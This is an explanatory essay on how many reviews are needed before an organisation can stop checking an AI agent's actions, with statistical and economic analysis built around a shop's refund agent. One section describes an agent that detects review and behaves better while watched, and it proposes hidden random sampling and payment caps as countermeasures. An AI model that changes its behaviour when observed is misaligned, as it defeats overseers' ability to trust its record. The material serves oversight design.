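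To allow errors without relaxing the limit, the shop has to review more refunds. With a perfect reviewer, showing an error rate under 1% takes 299 reviews with no errors, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. *CORE-RL* also reports that the number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. If an agent's error rate is only slightly below the limit, the shop may therefore need a very long review to show it.

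Some reviews will end without a clear result. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a changed agent still works, has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials the lower confidence limit is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The shop should decide beforehand what it will do in that case, because choosing to review a few more uses after seeing the result changes the calculation.

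### Stopping when the record looks good

Suppose the shop sets no number in advance and ends the review after the first day with no errors. An agent that errs on 3% of refunds has only about a 5% chance of getting all of a given day's 100 refunds right, but a 62% chance of at least one such day in 20 working days. A manager who then looks up 100 clean reviews in the table will conclude that the error rate is probably below 3%, even though an agent with a 3% error rate was likely to produce that record under this procedure. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes how repeating a test designed for a fixed sample and stopping at the first favourable result makes false positives more common than the test allows.

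Taneja and Weber's own scheme has this weakness. A rejection sets the count back to zero, and the agent gets its promotion when it reaches the required run. They calculate that an agent that errs on exactly 5% of actions needs an average of 392 approvals to reach 59 in a row. They present this as the cost of the rule, but it also means that an agent at the very edge of what the organisation tolerates will eventually pass. So will one that errs 10% of the time, after about 5,000 approvals. The rule mostly affects how long a bad agent takes. (A good agent gets through quickly: one that errs on 1% of actions needs about 81.)

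The remedy is to keep the whole record, including the bad days. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the classic method for doing so. The organisation chooses a good error rate and a bad one, and Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, leaves it to choose the two risks as well, which for the shop are the risk of promoting a bad agent and the risk of rejecting a good one. After each case, the reviewer updates a ratio:

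```
Λ = P(record so far | good rate) / P(record so far | bad rate)
```

Suppose the shop considers a 1% error rate good and a 5% error rate bad, and accepts a 5% risk of promoting a bad agent and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one. The likelihood ratio of good to bad starts at 1. Each correct refund multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The shop promotes the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise it reviews another refund.

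The agent qualifies for promotion after 72 refunds if it makes no errors. Each error adds about 39 correct refunds to that requirement. The test ends in rejection if the agent makes two errors in the first eight refunds or three in the first 48.

A fixed sample with the same two risks needs 181 reviews. Wald's test takes about 110 on average if the agent errs on 1% of refunds, and about 80 if it errs on 5%. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* calls the average saving in observations considerable. The test is slowest when the agent's error rate is between these two. At 2.5%, it takes about 165 reviews on average, occasionally far more, and the agent is promoted about half the time. An organisation with few reviewers should set a maximum number of reviews beforehand and treat an agent that reaches it as not yet ready.

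A newer family of tests controls the risk of wrongly promoting a bad agent even if the organisation looks at the results whenever it likes and stops for any reason. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* explains them through betting. The shop starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that its agent errs on at least 5% of refunds. It can use the same multipliers as before, 1.042 for a correct refund and 0.2 for a wrong one. If the agent really errs on 5%, the money stays level on average:

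```
0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1
```

In a game that is fair on average, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop may therefore promote the agent as soon as the stake reaches 20 units, and an agent that errs on 5% or more of refunds has at most a 5% chance of being promoted. Reaching 20 units takes 73 clean refunds, compared with 59 for a fixed sample. The 14 extra reviews let the shop check the results at any time.

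The betting method also works when one refund affects the next. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that agents' failures in multi-agent systems are not independent, and it uses the method to certify those systems. Wald's test is the special case in which the bettor tunes the bets optimally. For most organisations the betting method is the better choice, because managers will look at the results early even if told to wait.

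### Using what the organisation already knows

None of these methods use the months of drafts that employees checked before the shop let its agent issue refunds. Bayesian methods can include them in the prior, which is the set of probabilities the organisation first assigns to the possible error rates. It then updates those probabilities after every verdict.

If the shop starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean refunds the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(n + 2). That is 1 in 12 after ten clean refunds and 1 in 102 after a hundred. This prior barely reduces the number of reviews needed, because the shop still needs 298 clean ones to be 95% sure that the error rate is under 1%.

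With better prior evidence, the shop needs fewer live reviews. If it counts each of 100 earlier clean drafts as a full case, it needs 198 clean live reviews, and if it counts each as half a case, it needs 248. Half seems more defensible, since checked drafts are weaker evidence than live refunds. But any discount is a judgement, and a manager who wants the review to end will be tempted to give the drafts too much weight, so the shop should set the discount before it sees the first live result.

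*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies Bayesian methods to tests of language models, relies on another advantage of these methods. The updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the data, not on why the organisation stopped collecting cases. This doesn't help the manager who waited for a clean day, because the calculation must also include the earlier days. If the agent made nine errors in its first 300 refunds and none in the next 100, the chance of an error on the next refund is 2.5%. Counting only the clean day gives 1%.

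There is disagreement about whether this makes it safe to check the results often. The Bayesian answer is right on average when the prior correctly describes the agents. If the prior is too favourable, each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass, and only the betting test limits how often that happens. An organisation with good evidence for its prior can use the Bayesian method and review fewer uses, but one that is guessing would do better with the betting test.

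Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety engineering, requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below a certain level. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever one leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles and finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

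*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to a vehicle that moves to new conditions, much as the shop's agent moves from a quiet May to the week after Christmas. In its invented example, an assessor has 84% confidence in a vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in the new conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises that to about 90%, and further old evidence would add almost nothing. On those assumptions, an old record adds some confidence, but new cases soon matter more.

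### Moving between full review and sampling

Factories faced a similar problem with goods coming off a production line. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan that never makes a final decision about the process. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen without bias. As soon as an inspected item is bad, go back to step 1.

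Suppose the shop reviews every refund until 100 in a row are right, then checks one in ten. If the agent's true error rate is p, the long-run share of refunds under review and the share that remain wrong are

```
F = f / ( f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i )
share left wrong = p(1 − F)
```

The second line assumes pre-release review and an employee who corrects every error in the refunds reviewed.

| Agent's error rate | Share of refunds reviewed | Share of all refunds left wrong |
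|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% |

The share of refunds left wrong never rises above about 1.1%, because a worse agent spends more of its time under full review. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. The plan also makes it less risky to end full review after the first good run. A bad agent will sometimes get 100 refunds in a row right by luck, but reviewers keep sampling its work and will probably return it to full review.

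If reviewers check one refund in ten, an average of nine wrong refunds go out before a reviewer catches one, whatever the error rate. Catching the first one takes about a day if a new model version starts getting 10% of refunds wrong, and about ten days if it gets 1% wrong.

Dodge's limit depends on how reliably the inspector corrects bad items, and *Development, evaluation, and selection of a dodge continuous sampling plan* examines what happens when that correction is imperfect. If the shop's reviewer misses 30% of errors, the share of refunds left wrong no longer has a low maximum, because even full review lets errors through. At an error rate of 10%, about 3% of all refunds stay wrong even though the shop reviews nearly every one.

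The limit also assumes that the error rate is stable. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but with the shop's settings it rises from 1.1% to 8.2%. Hryniewicz notes a common criticism that the higher figure describes a process controlled by an "evil demon" who knows the inspector's schedule. That is less far-fetched for refunds than for a factory, because a dishonest customer who notices that claims have started going through at once may send in more of them.

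A more practical difficulty is that the plan returns to full review after a single bad item. For an agent that errs on 1% of refunds, the shop would sample for about ten working days, review everything for nearly two, and then start again. Employees would have to be available at short notice each time full review resumed. Dodge and Torrey later developed two gentler versions. In one, full inspection resumes only if a second bad item appears soon after the first. The other adds a check of the next four items after a bad one, to guard against a sudden fault. Lieberman and Solomon added several levels of sampling, so that a long good record could reduce checking from one in ten to, say, one in a hundred. The four-item check seems well suited to an agent, because a broken tool or a bad prompt tends to cause several errors close together.

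### Whether later cases resemble the reviewed ones

Every limit so far describes the kind of case the reviewers saw. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and that the certified figure can change substantially when those assumptions change.

The first problem is that the limit for a mixture of cases doesn't apply to each class within it. Suppose the shop's 250 clean refunds are spread evenly over ten classes, such as late parcels, damaged goods and duplicate charges. The limit for the whole mixture is 1.2%, but each class has only 25 reviews, so its limit is about 11%. To be 95% sure about all ten classes at once, the shop has to use a limit of about 19% for each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies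 separately to subgroups of patients, such as age groups, and the same is true of classes of refunds.

Rare classes are the hardest to judge. If damaged goods make up 2% of refunds and the agent gets 40% of them wrong, its overall error rate is only 0.8%, and it has a 13% chance of making no errors in 250 refunds. The shop could stop reviewing refunds for late parcels after 299 clean cases and keep reading every claim for damaged goods until that class has enough clean cases of its own.

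Early cases may also be easier than later ones, because the shop started in a quiet month or because a cautious manager gave the agent the simplest claims first. Suppose that 10% of January's refunds are for gifts, which never came up during the review. The 250 clean refunds provide no evidence about gifts, so in the worst case the agent gets every gift refund wrong and the January error rate is about 11%. Conditions can also change after the review ends, which is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for repeated evaluation over time. Continued sampling would catch some of the resulting errors, and a short return to full review before a known change, such as the Christmas season, would catch more.

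A reviewer also learns less from similar cases than from different ones. If a lorry breaks down and ten customers claim for the same late delivery, reviewing all ten claims teaches the reviewer little more than reviewing one. In an extreme case, if 250 refunds consisted of 25 such groups, the true limit would lie between 1.2% and 11%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a conservative Bayesian way to allow for this. A simpler precaution is to count each group as one case.

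Taneja and Weber describe a problem that reviewing more cases would not solve. They measure how often the agent fails while a person checks it, but they need to know how often it will fail without that person. They cannot work this out from their log, and they know of no way to make that possible. An organisation can partly solve the problem by counting every refused action as an error by the agent, even though the reviewer prevented the harm. This count would still not account for errors the reviewer missed or any change in how people behave once the checking stops.

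Running many reviews at once makes a wrong promotion more likely. If a company reviews 100 authorities, each at 95% confidence, then in the worst case, where every agent's error rate is right at the limit, it should expect to promote about five wrongly and is almost certain to promote at least one. A company with mostly good agents would make fewer mistakes, but a large company should still ask for a higher confidence level than one with a single agent.

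### Disasters too rare to appear

Some errors are so serious that even one in 100,000 refunds would be too many. The shop would need about 300,000 clean reviews to rule out that rate, which would take 12 years at 100 reviews each working day. Even a fault that affects one in 10,000 refunds has less than a 3% chance of appearing in a review of 250, but a 92% chance of appearing at least once in the following year's 25,000 refunds.

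Engineers who certify aircraft software reached the same conclusion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

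Littlewood and Strigini showed that a Bayesian calculation has the same problem. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program run for some period without failure, the program has an even chance of running without failure for the same period again. After 250 clean refunds, the shop should therefore give even odds that the next 250 will include an error. To be confident after a thousand-hour test that the program will run for a million hours without failure, the observer would need to have believed it almost from the start.

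Faster testing is of limited help because the results still have to be judged. Butler and Finelli accept that a system which handles one input a month in service, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, could be tested thoroughly in 16 days. The shop could likewise run its agent on a million simulated refunds, but software would have to decide which of the million answers were wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and its judgement of right and wrong could be trusted.

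The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing the organisation can pay for. They rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that this limit is a fixed figure such as one in 10,000.

Later Bayesian work offers partial answers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the testing a vehicle needs to a feasible amount if the assessor already has high confidence in the vehicle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues that builds confidence in stages. A few vehicles drive first, which keeps the total risk small while the evidence is thin, and each failure-free period justifies a somewhat larger deployment. This resembles an audit-first rollout that also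 limits the number of cases. The method still needs a starting belief based on something other than the driving.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that this belief could come from pairing the learned system with a simpler safety system that can prevent accidents by itself and that engineers can verify with ordinary methods. The shop already has such a system, because its payment software refuses any refund above $100. The shop therefore doesn't need 300,000 reviews to know that the agent can't send a customer $10,000. A cap on the total the agent may pay out in a day would also limit the damage from a fault that no reviewer has seen.

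## When the review is worth its cost

The shop can now calculate how many clean reviews it would need to show a given error rate, but it also has to decide whether those reviews are worth paying for. A review costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $60, so checking refunds that are almost certainly right loses money.

### When a single check pays for itself

Let ε be the agent's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate, L the loss from an error that takes effect, and c the cost of a review. Pre-release review of one refund prevents an average loss of dεL, so it pays for itself when

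```
dεL > c,   which means   ε > c / (dL)
```

If a review costs $2, an error costs $60, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the break-even error rate is 2/(0.7 × 60), or about 4.8%. A hundred reviews cost $200 and prevent $210 of losses at an error rate of 5%, but only $42 at 1%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for deciding which machine-read invoices and bank statements a person should check. It also recommends that organisations count the correct results that reviewers change by mistake. If the shop's reviewer wrongly refused one in a hundred good refunds, and each mistake cost $20 in complaints, the break-even rate would rise to about 5.2%.

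The shop can partly choose the detection rate by deciding how deeply to check refunds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checks as ranging from spotting obvious errors to recomputing the answer independently, with deeper checks costing more. Suppose a $6 review would catch 90% of wrong refunds. The extra $4 prevents another $12 of loss per wrong refund, so the shop should pay it only if the agent gets more than a third of refunds wrong.

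Reviewers may make a similar calculation themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review AI drafts containing figures from company accounts. Its instructions included the time needed for checking and the time lost if an error was missed. In almost every review, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near the break-even error rate. At a 5% error rate, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30 minutes, the model checked every line in 54% of reviews.

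A shop employee may behave quite differently from that model, because the employee does not pay the $60. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If so, the 70% detection rate could fall once employees learn that the agent is usually right.

### What the first 50 reviews buy

On the first day, the shop doesn't know how often its agent errs. Suppose that nine agents in ten err on 1% of refunds and one in ten errs on 20%. If the shop knew that its agent erred on 1%, it would not review any refunds.

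The average error rate is then 2.9%, below the 4.8% at which a single check pays for itself. Reviewing the first 50 refunds costs $100 and prevents about $61 of losses. The remaining $39 is the net cost of finding out whether the agent is a bad one.

A bad agent costs the shop $12 per refund. Under post-hoc monitoring, somebody withdraws it after m refunds, by which time it has cost $12 × m. The average loss from bad agents is a tenth of that, or $1.20 × m. On a rough estimate, a $100 review that avoids this loss pays for itself once m exceeds 83.

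The rough estimate ignores the errors that reviewers miss, the bad agents that pass, and the ordinary errors of good agents that reviewers catch. Suppose the shop keeps its earlier rule of failing an agent at the third detected error in 50, which lets about 2% of the bad agents through. The average saving compared with post-hoc monitoring is

```
saving = π·ε_b·L·[(1 − s)·m − (1 − d)·n]  +  (1 − π)·d·ε_g·L·n  −  c·n
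       = 1.174m − 99.1   (in dollars)
```

Here π is the share of bad agents, ε_b and ε_g are the error rates of bad and good agents, s is the chance that a bad agent passes, and n is the number of reviews. The first term covers the avoided losses from a bad agent, and the second covers the good agent's errors that the reviewer catches. The break-even point is 84 refunds, close to the rough estimate because the corrections nearly cancel.

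If monitoring would notice a bad agent within 20 refunds, the review loses the shop $76 on average. At 200 refunds it saves $136, and at 1,000 it saves about $1,070. The break-even point also moves when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Refunds before monitoring notices, at break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| The shop stops the review at the third detected error | 71 |
| Review is after the fact and recovers half the money from each detected error | 110 |
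| The bad agent errs on 10% of refunds | 218 |
| Only one agent in 100 is bad | 690 |

At 100 refunds a day, 84 refunds is less than a day's work, so monitoring would have to be very quick to beat the review. If the shop noticed only 5% of wrong refunds and acted on the third one it noticed, a bad agent would issue about 300 refunds first. Actual delays vary widely in the records of deployed agents.

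The three regimes can also be compared over a year of 25,000 refunds, assuming that monitoring takes 200 refunds to detect a bad agent and that the shop withdraws any agent it finds to be bad.

| Regime | Average cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Audit-first rollout, 50 reviews | $13,600 |
| Post-hoc monitoring | $13,740 |
| Standing pre-approval | $49,080 |

Audit-first rollout comes out ahead by only $136, which a busy manager might reasonably ignore. Most of the cost in the first two rows comes from the good agent's 1% error rate, and neither arrangement reduces those losses much. Standing pre-approval does reduce them, but reviewing a good agent costs $50,000 a year and prevents $10,500 of losses.

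The shop must also choose between holding refunds for review and checking them afterwards. If the shop can recover half the money from bad refunds, holding a refund during the review period prevents an average of 61 cents more loss than checking it afterwards. Holding is therefore cheaper only if making a customer wait costs the shop less than 61 cents.

### When an error costs $1 million

Now suppose another organisation's agent authorises large transfers, and each wrong one costs $1 million. If a review still costs $2 and catches 70% of errors, the break-even error rate is one in 350,000. The organisation would need about 1.5 million clean reviews to show that its agent's error rate was lower, so no realistic record would justify ending the review.

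A hypothetical agent makes 1,000 transfers, with an error rate of one in 10,000. Each unreviewed transfer has an expected loss of $100. Each reviewed transfer costs $2 for the review, plus an expected $30 from errors the reviewer misses.

| Regime | Expected cost of 1,000 transfers |
|---|---|
| Standing pre-approval | $32,000 |
| Audit-first rollout, 250 reviews | $83,000 |
| Post-hoc monitoring | $100,000 |

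The agent would get through 250 reviews without an error more than 97% of the time, and the organisation would then remove a check that was saving it $68 per transfer. Fast monitoring would not help much, because even a single error costs $1 million.

Whether review is worthwhile depends on the cost of checking as well as the size of the loss. If each transfer needed $2,000 of a specialist's time to check, the break-even rate would be one in 350, and checking this agent would cost far more than it saved. *The Checking Problem* (2026) adds that an AI tool can save money even under full review if checking costs much less than producing the work, as with copying fields from a form. The tool does not save money when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so an organisation considering standing pre-approval should also compare it with leaving the work to people.

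*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about grave errors with a formula for the share of actions, a, that an agent takes without review:

```
T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)
```

T is the average cost per action, c is the cost of reviewing an action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, T is lowest when the organisation reviews everything if h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, it should still review everything when h exceeds c, but reviewing some actions can be best even when h is below c. In the book's low-stakes example, where h is about a third of c, the organisation should review about a fifth of actions.

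The shop's good agent is a low-stakes case, where the expected harm is 60 cents and a review costs $2. Whether some permanent review is worth its cost depends on whether one wrong refund leads to others, for instance because the agent treats earlier refunds as precedents. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error and that h is already known, so it leaves out the value of what the organisation learns from an early review.

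### What these sums leave out

The shop's $2 covers the reviewer's time but not the customer's wait. Suppose refunds arrive at random moments, 100 a day on average, and the reviewer can handle 110. The average time from arrival to verdict, by a standard queueing formula, is 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. If arrivals rise to 108 a day, the average becomes four hours. At 110, the queue grows without limit.

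If an hour's wait costs the shop 25 cents in follow-up messages and lost goodwill, the break-even error rate rises from 4.8% to 5.2% with the short queue and 7.1% with the long one. The four-hour wait costs $1, which is more than the 61 cents that holding a refund saves, so the shop would do better to pay refunds immediately and check them afterwards.

Adding agents lengthens the review queue because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, review capacity does not grow with the agents' output. A company with ten new authorities to review at once may have to prioritize, and the one with the highest expected loss per minute of review is a sensible place to start.

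The shop's sums also treat errors as independent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examined records of coding agents and found that incidents were easier to predict with a model in which each incident temporarily raises the risk of another. That would favour a short return to review after an error. If one wrong refund raised the error rate to 8% for the next 20 refunds, reviewing those 20 would cost $40 and prevent $67 of losses. The paper also includes a penalty for each handoff between human and agent, which makes frequent switching less attractive. The shop's sums omit this penalty.

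Finally, the calculation assumes that the shop gives a good agent another review period if it fails by bad luck, which costs less than $1 per agent on average. If a manager scrapped the agent instead, the shop could lose thousands of dollars in savings.

### Checking before harm and charging for it afterwards

Economists have long compared these two approaches in the control of accidents. A government can require precautions in advance, or it can let people act and make them pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, identifies four considerations that decide which works better:

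- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk;
- whether the party could pay for the full harm;
- whether anyone would sue;
- the administrative cost of each approach.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell's mathematical companion to the article, considers a party who can spend x on care and thereby reduce the probability p(x) of an accident. Society would want the party to minimise x + p(x)h, where h is the harm. A party who faces only liability minimises

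```
x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)
```

where q is the chance of a lawsuit after harm and y is what the party owns. Suppose the company that supplies the shop's agent must repay wrong refunds, but the shop traces only one in four back to the agent. The supplier then has a reason to invest in prevention as if a $60 error cost $15. If a transfer agent's supplier owns $200,000, even certain liability makes a $1 million error count as only $200,000.

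Regulation avoids this weakness, but Shavell's regulator can't observe each party's potential harm. It therefore sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lenient for the most dangerous. A company that required 250 reviews for every new authority would have the same problem, because it would check $5 store credits as thoroughly as $5,000 refunds.

When liability is imperfect but still has some force, Shavell finds that combining it with regulation is best, and that the required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone. The shop example is similar. A review of 25 refunds with the same three-error rule lets 30% of bad agents pass, but it costs only $50. It is better than the 50-refund review if monitoring takes between about 60 and 150 refunds to detect a bad agent. Above 150, the longer review is better.

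Checking only after harm has occurred also has an inherent cost advantage over checking regardless, and it allows a more detailed examination of each case (Shavell, 2012). With an error rate of 1%, the shop could spend an hour investigating each wrong refund and still use less time than it would take to look briefly at all hundred. This works only for errors that come to light.

The comparison has an important limit. Liability works because people take more care when carelessness will cost them money, but a language model pays no damages. Shavell's argument applies to the companies that supply and run the agent. Liability gives them a reason to test the agent properly, but it does not make the agent more careful.

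### Random audits

Economists have also developed a theory of sampling, mainly for tax. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, study an authority that can learn a taxpayer's true income only by paying for an audit. They find that, under very general conditions, the authority should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports prove truthful.

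Random checks save money because the chance of an audit changes behaviour. Suppose a dishonest customer can gain $45 from a false claim but would lose an account worth $450 if caught. The claim stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 9%. If checks catch 70% of false claims, the shop would have to check 13% of claims, at a cost of $26 a day. The customer must know that the shop checks claims but be unable to predict which ones.

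Such a policy is hard to keep up. Once people report honestly, each further audit costs money and finds little. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes this problem and adds that outsiders find it very hard to tell whether an authority really follows a random policy or puts effort into its audits. The shop would have this problem too. If its employees check ten refunds a day for 20 working days and the agent errs on 1%, the checks cost $400 and catch one or two errors. A manager who judges the checks by the errors they find will soon cut them.

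It is therefore better to make the decision in advance and outside the team that does the checking. Di Porto estimates what is lost in Italian tax audits when decentralised auditors decide on enforcement instead of following a policy fixed beforehand. The shop could have software draw each day's sample, log the draw, and alert the finance manager to any sampled case that nobody reviewed.

### Starting small

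The closest parallel to audit-first rollout comes from the economics of business partnerships. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) tried to explain why firms in rich countries often start with a small trial order from a new supplier in a poorer country. In their model, the buyer can invest fully at once, run a pilot that may reveal whether the supplier is capable, or look for another supplier.

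For an organisation introducing an agent, those choices correspond roughly to post-hoc monitoring, a review period and not using the agent. Suppose that a successful agent is worth $10,000, that installing it costs $4,000 which the organisation can't recover, and that a $400 pilot always reveals whether it works but reduces the value of later benefits and costs by 5% through delay. If p is the chance of success, the expected values are

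```
install now:   10,000p − 4,000
pilot first:   0.95p(10,000 − 4,000) − 400
do nothing:    0
```

The pilot is best when p is between about 7% and 84%. Below that range the organisation should leave the agent alone, and above it the pilot is not worthwhile. Rauch and Watson similarly find that starting small suits partners with middling prospects. They also find that starting small becomes more attractive when a replacement partner is expensive to find, and when the project is riskier, even if the expected return from starting big stays the same.

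Their pilot reveals whether the supplier can do the work. Other models by Watson deal with partners who may not want to cooperate. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson 1999), the partners begin with low stakes because each is unsure of the other's intentions and either can cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that in the best equilibria the stakes grow, and good and bad partners separate quickly, however pessimistic the two sides were at first.

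Raising the stakes in small steps exposes an impatient opportunist early in such a relationship. Suppose a partner can betray once, keep the current stake and leave, and values next month's money at 90% of this month's. If the stake will rise from $100 to $500 next month, waiting is worth $450, so the partner behaves well for now. If it will rise only to $105, waiting is worth $94.50, so the partner betrays at once, while little is at stake. A partner who doesn't mind waiting will stay hidden under either schedule.

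### An agent that can tell when it is under review

The possibility of a patient opportunist raises a serious objection to the whole method. A review period gives evidence of how an agent behaves while people check everything it does, but the organisation wants to know how it will behave once they stop. If the agent can tell the two situations apart, its record under review may not predict its later behaviour.

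An agent could detect that its actions are being reviewed in several ways. Its instructions may mention a reviewer, the payment tool may return "awaiting approval" instead of "sent", and refunds may take hours during review and seconds afterwards. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, reported that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that this can make them behave better.

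An agent may behave differently under review without any intent to deceive. When its input includes "awaiting approval", it may produce the careful answers that accompanied such messages in its training data. It may also propose doubtful refunds more freely when told that a person will check them, which would make its record during review look worse than its later work.

An agent that errs on 1% of refunds under review and 20% afterwards will almost always pass the shop's 50-refund test. It would usually pass a longer test that allowed the same error rate, too. The shop then has to find the problem through monitoring, just as it would have without the review. If one agent in ten behaves this way, the shop loses about $82 on average by running the review, however slow its monitoring is.

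One reply is to keep sampling refunds for as long as the agent runs. If the agent can't tell which ones people will check, it can't save its errors for the rest. So the shop should draw the sample only after the agent has committed to an action, and the tool should return the same message whether or not a person will review the action.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) formalises this reply. Its simplest method sends every decision with a confidence score below a threshold to a person, checks each of the others at random with probability γ, and adjusts the threshold as reviewers find errors. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles near a target the organisation chooses. The proof holds even if the agent changes its behaviour in response to past audits, provided it can't predict the random draw for the current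 case.

The guarantee needs a fair number of errors to work with. The gap between the target and the actual share of escaped errors is at most

```
(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors)
```

where η sets how far the threshold moves after an error. If γ and η are both 0.1, an agent with 250 expected errors a year stays within 8 percentage points of the target. With 25 errors the margin is 80 points, which is almost no guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues describe an alternative measure for cases where errors are rare. They also assume that the auditor catches and corrects every error, whereas the shop's reviewer misses 30%.

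Permanent sampling is also expensive: checking ten refunds a day before release costs $5,000 a year and prevents about $1,050 of losses from a good agent's ordinary errors. If the agent suddenly began to err on 20% of refunds, sampling would catch its third error after about 214 refunds and $2,400 of losses. Monitoring that needed 1,000 refunds to detect the change would allow $12,000 of losses. In that case, sampling pays only if the chance of such a change in a given year is above about 40%. If monitoring needed 5,000 refunds, the threshold would fall to about 7%. A shop with good monitoring should probably sample fewer than ten refunds a day.

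The other reply is to raise limits in steps, so that an agent that changes its behaviour can do only modest damage before somebody notices. The shop could start with limits of $20 per refund and $200 per day, then raise them to $50 and $500. With a daily cap of $500, the most it can lose over ten working days is $5,000, even if every refund is wrong and every earlier review was misleading. The payment software enforces the cap, so it works regardless of the agent's motives or whether the agent knows that people are watching.

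The steps are less convincing as a test of the agent, because an agent that behaves well until it reaches the highest limit passes every earlier one. Small steps can expose an opportunistic human partner because people usually have some reason to take a gain now. Nobody knows whether any comparable impatience would lead a language model to misbehave early.

Both replies are weakest when a single action could be disastrous. If the shop samples one action in ten after the fact, it has a 90% chance of not checking the disastrous one, and any check would come too late to prevent the damage. Some actions, such as deleting a company's only copy of its customer records, have no harmless smaller version to start with. An organisation that can't limit the damage in some other way has to keep requiring approval before every such action, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would still let through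 30% of the disasters.

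## What hospitals and software projects learned from reviewing first uses

A hospital has much the same problem as the shop when it first lets a surgeon operate with a robot. The surgeon may have an excellent record in conventional operations, but that record is only indirect evidence of how well they will operate with the robot. Hospitals have reviewed clinicians' first uses of a new permission for years, and software projects do something similar with code from strangers.

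### Reviewing a clinician's new privilege

In an American hospital, a privilege is permission for a clinician to provide a particular treatment, much like an authority given to an agent. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires a focused review of every new privilege. Its *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation, so a surgeon who has worked at the hospital for 20 years is still reviewed when starting a new procedure.

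The hospital has to settle four things before any review begins:

- the criteria for judging performance;
- how it will monitor that particular privilege;
- how it will decide the length of the review;
- when someone from outside must do the monitoring.

The review starts on the day the clinician receives the privilege, even a temporary one. In the Joint Commission's example, a hospital grants temporary privileges on 1 July and its governing body doesn't meet until 15 September, but the review still starts on 1 July.

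The hospital must also collect evidence from its own patients. If a clinician works there too seldom to produce enough, the hospital may add records from another hospital where the clinician holds the same privilege, but it may not rely on those records alone. The shop could apply the same rule if its agent's supplier offers a long record from other shops. Those shops have different return policies and customers, so their record might shorten the shop's own review but shouldn't replace it.

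The Joint Commission doesn't set a number of cases to review or require anyone to check every case. A hospital may combine direct observation with periodic reading of patient charts, complaints and colleagues' opinions. A focused review can therefore be much looser than a review period for an agent.

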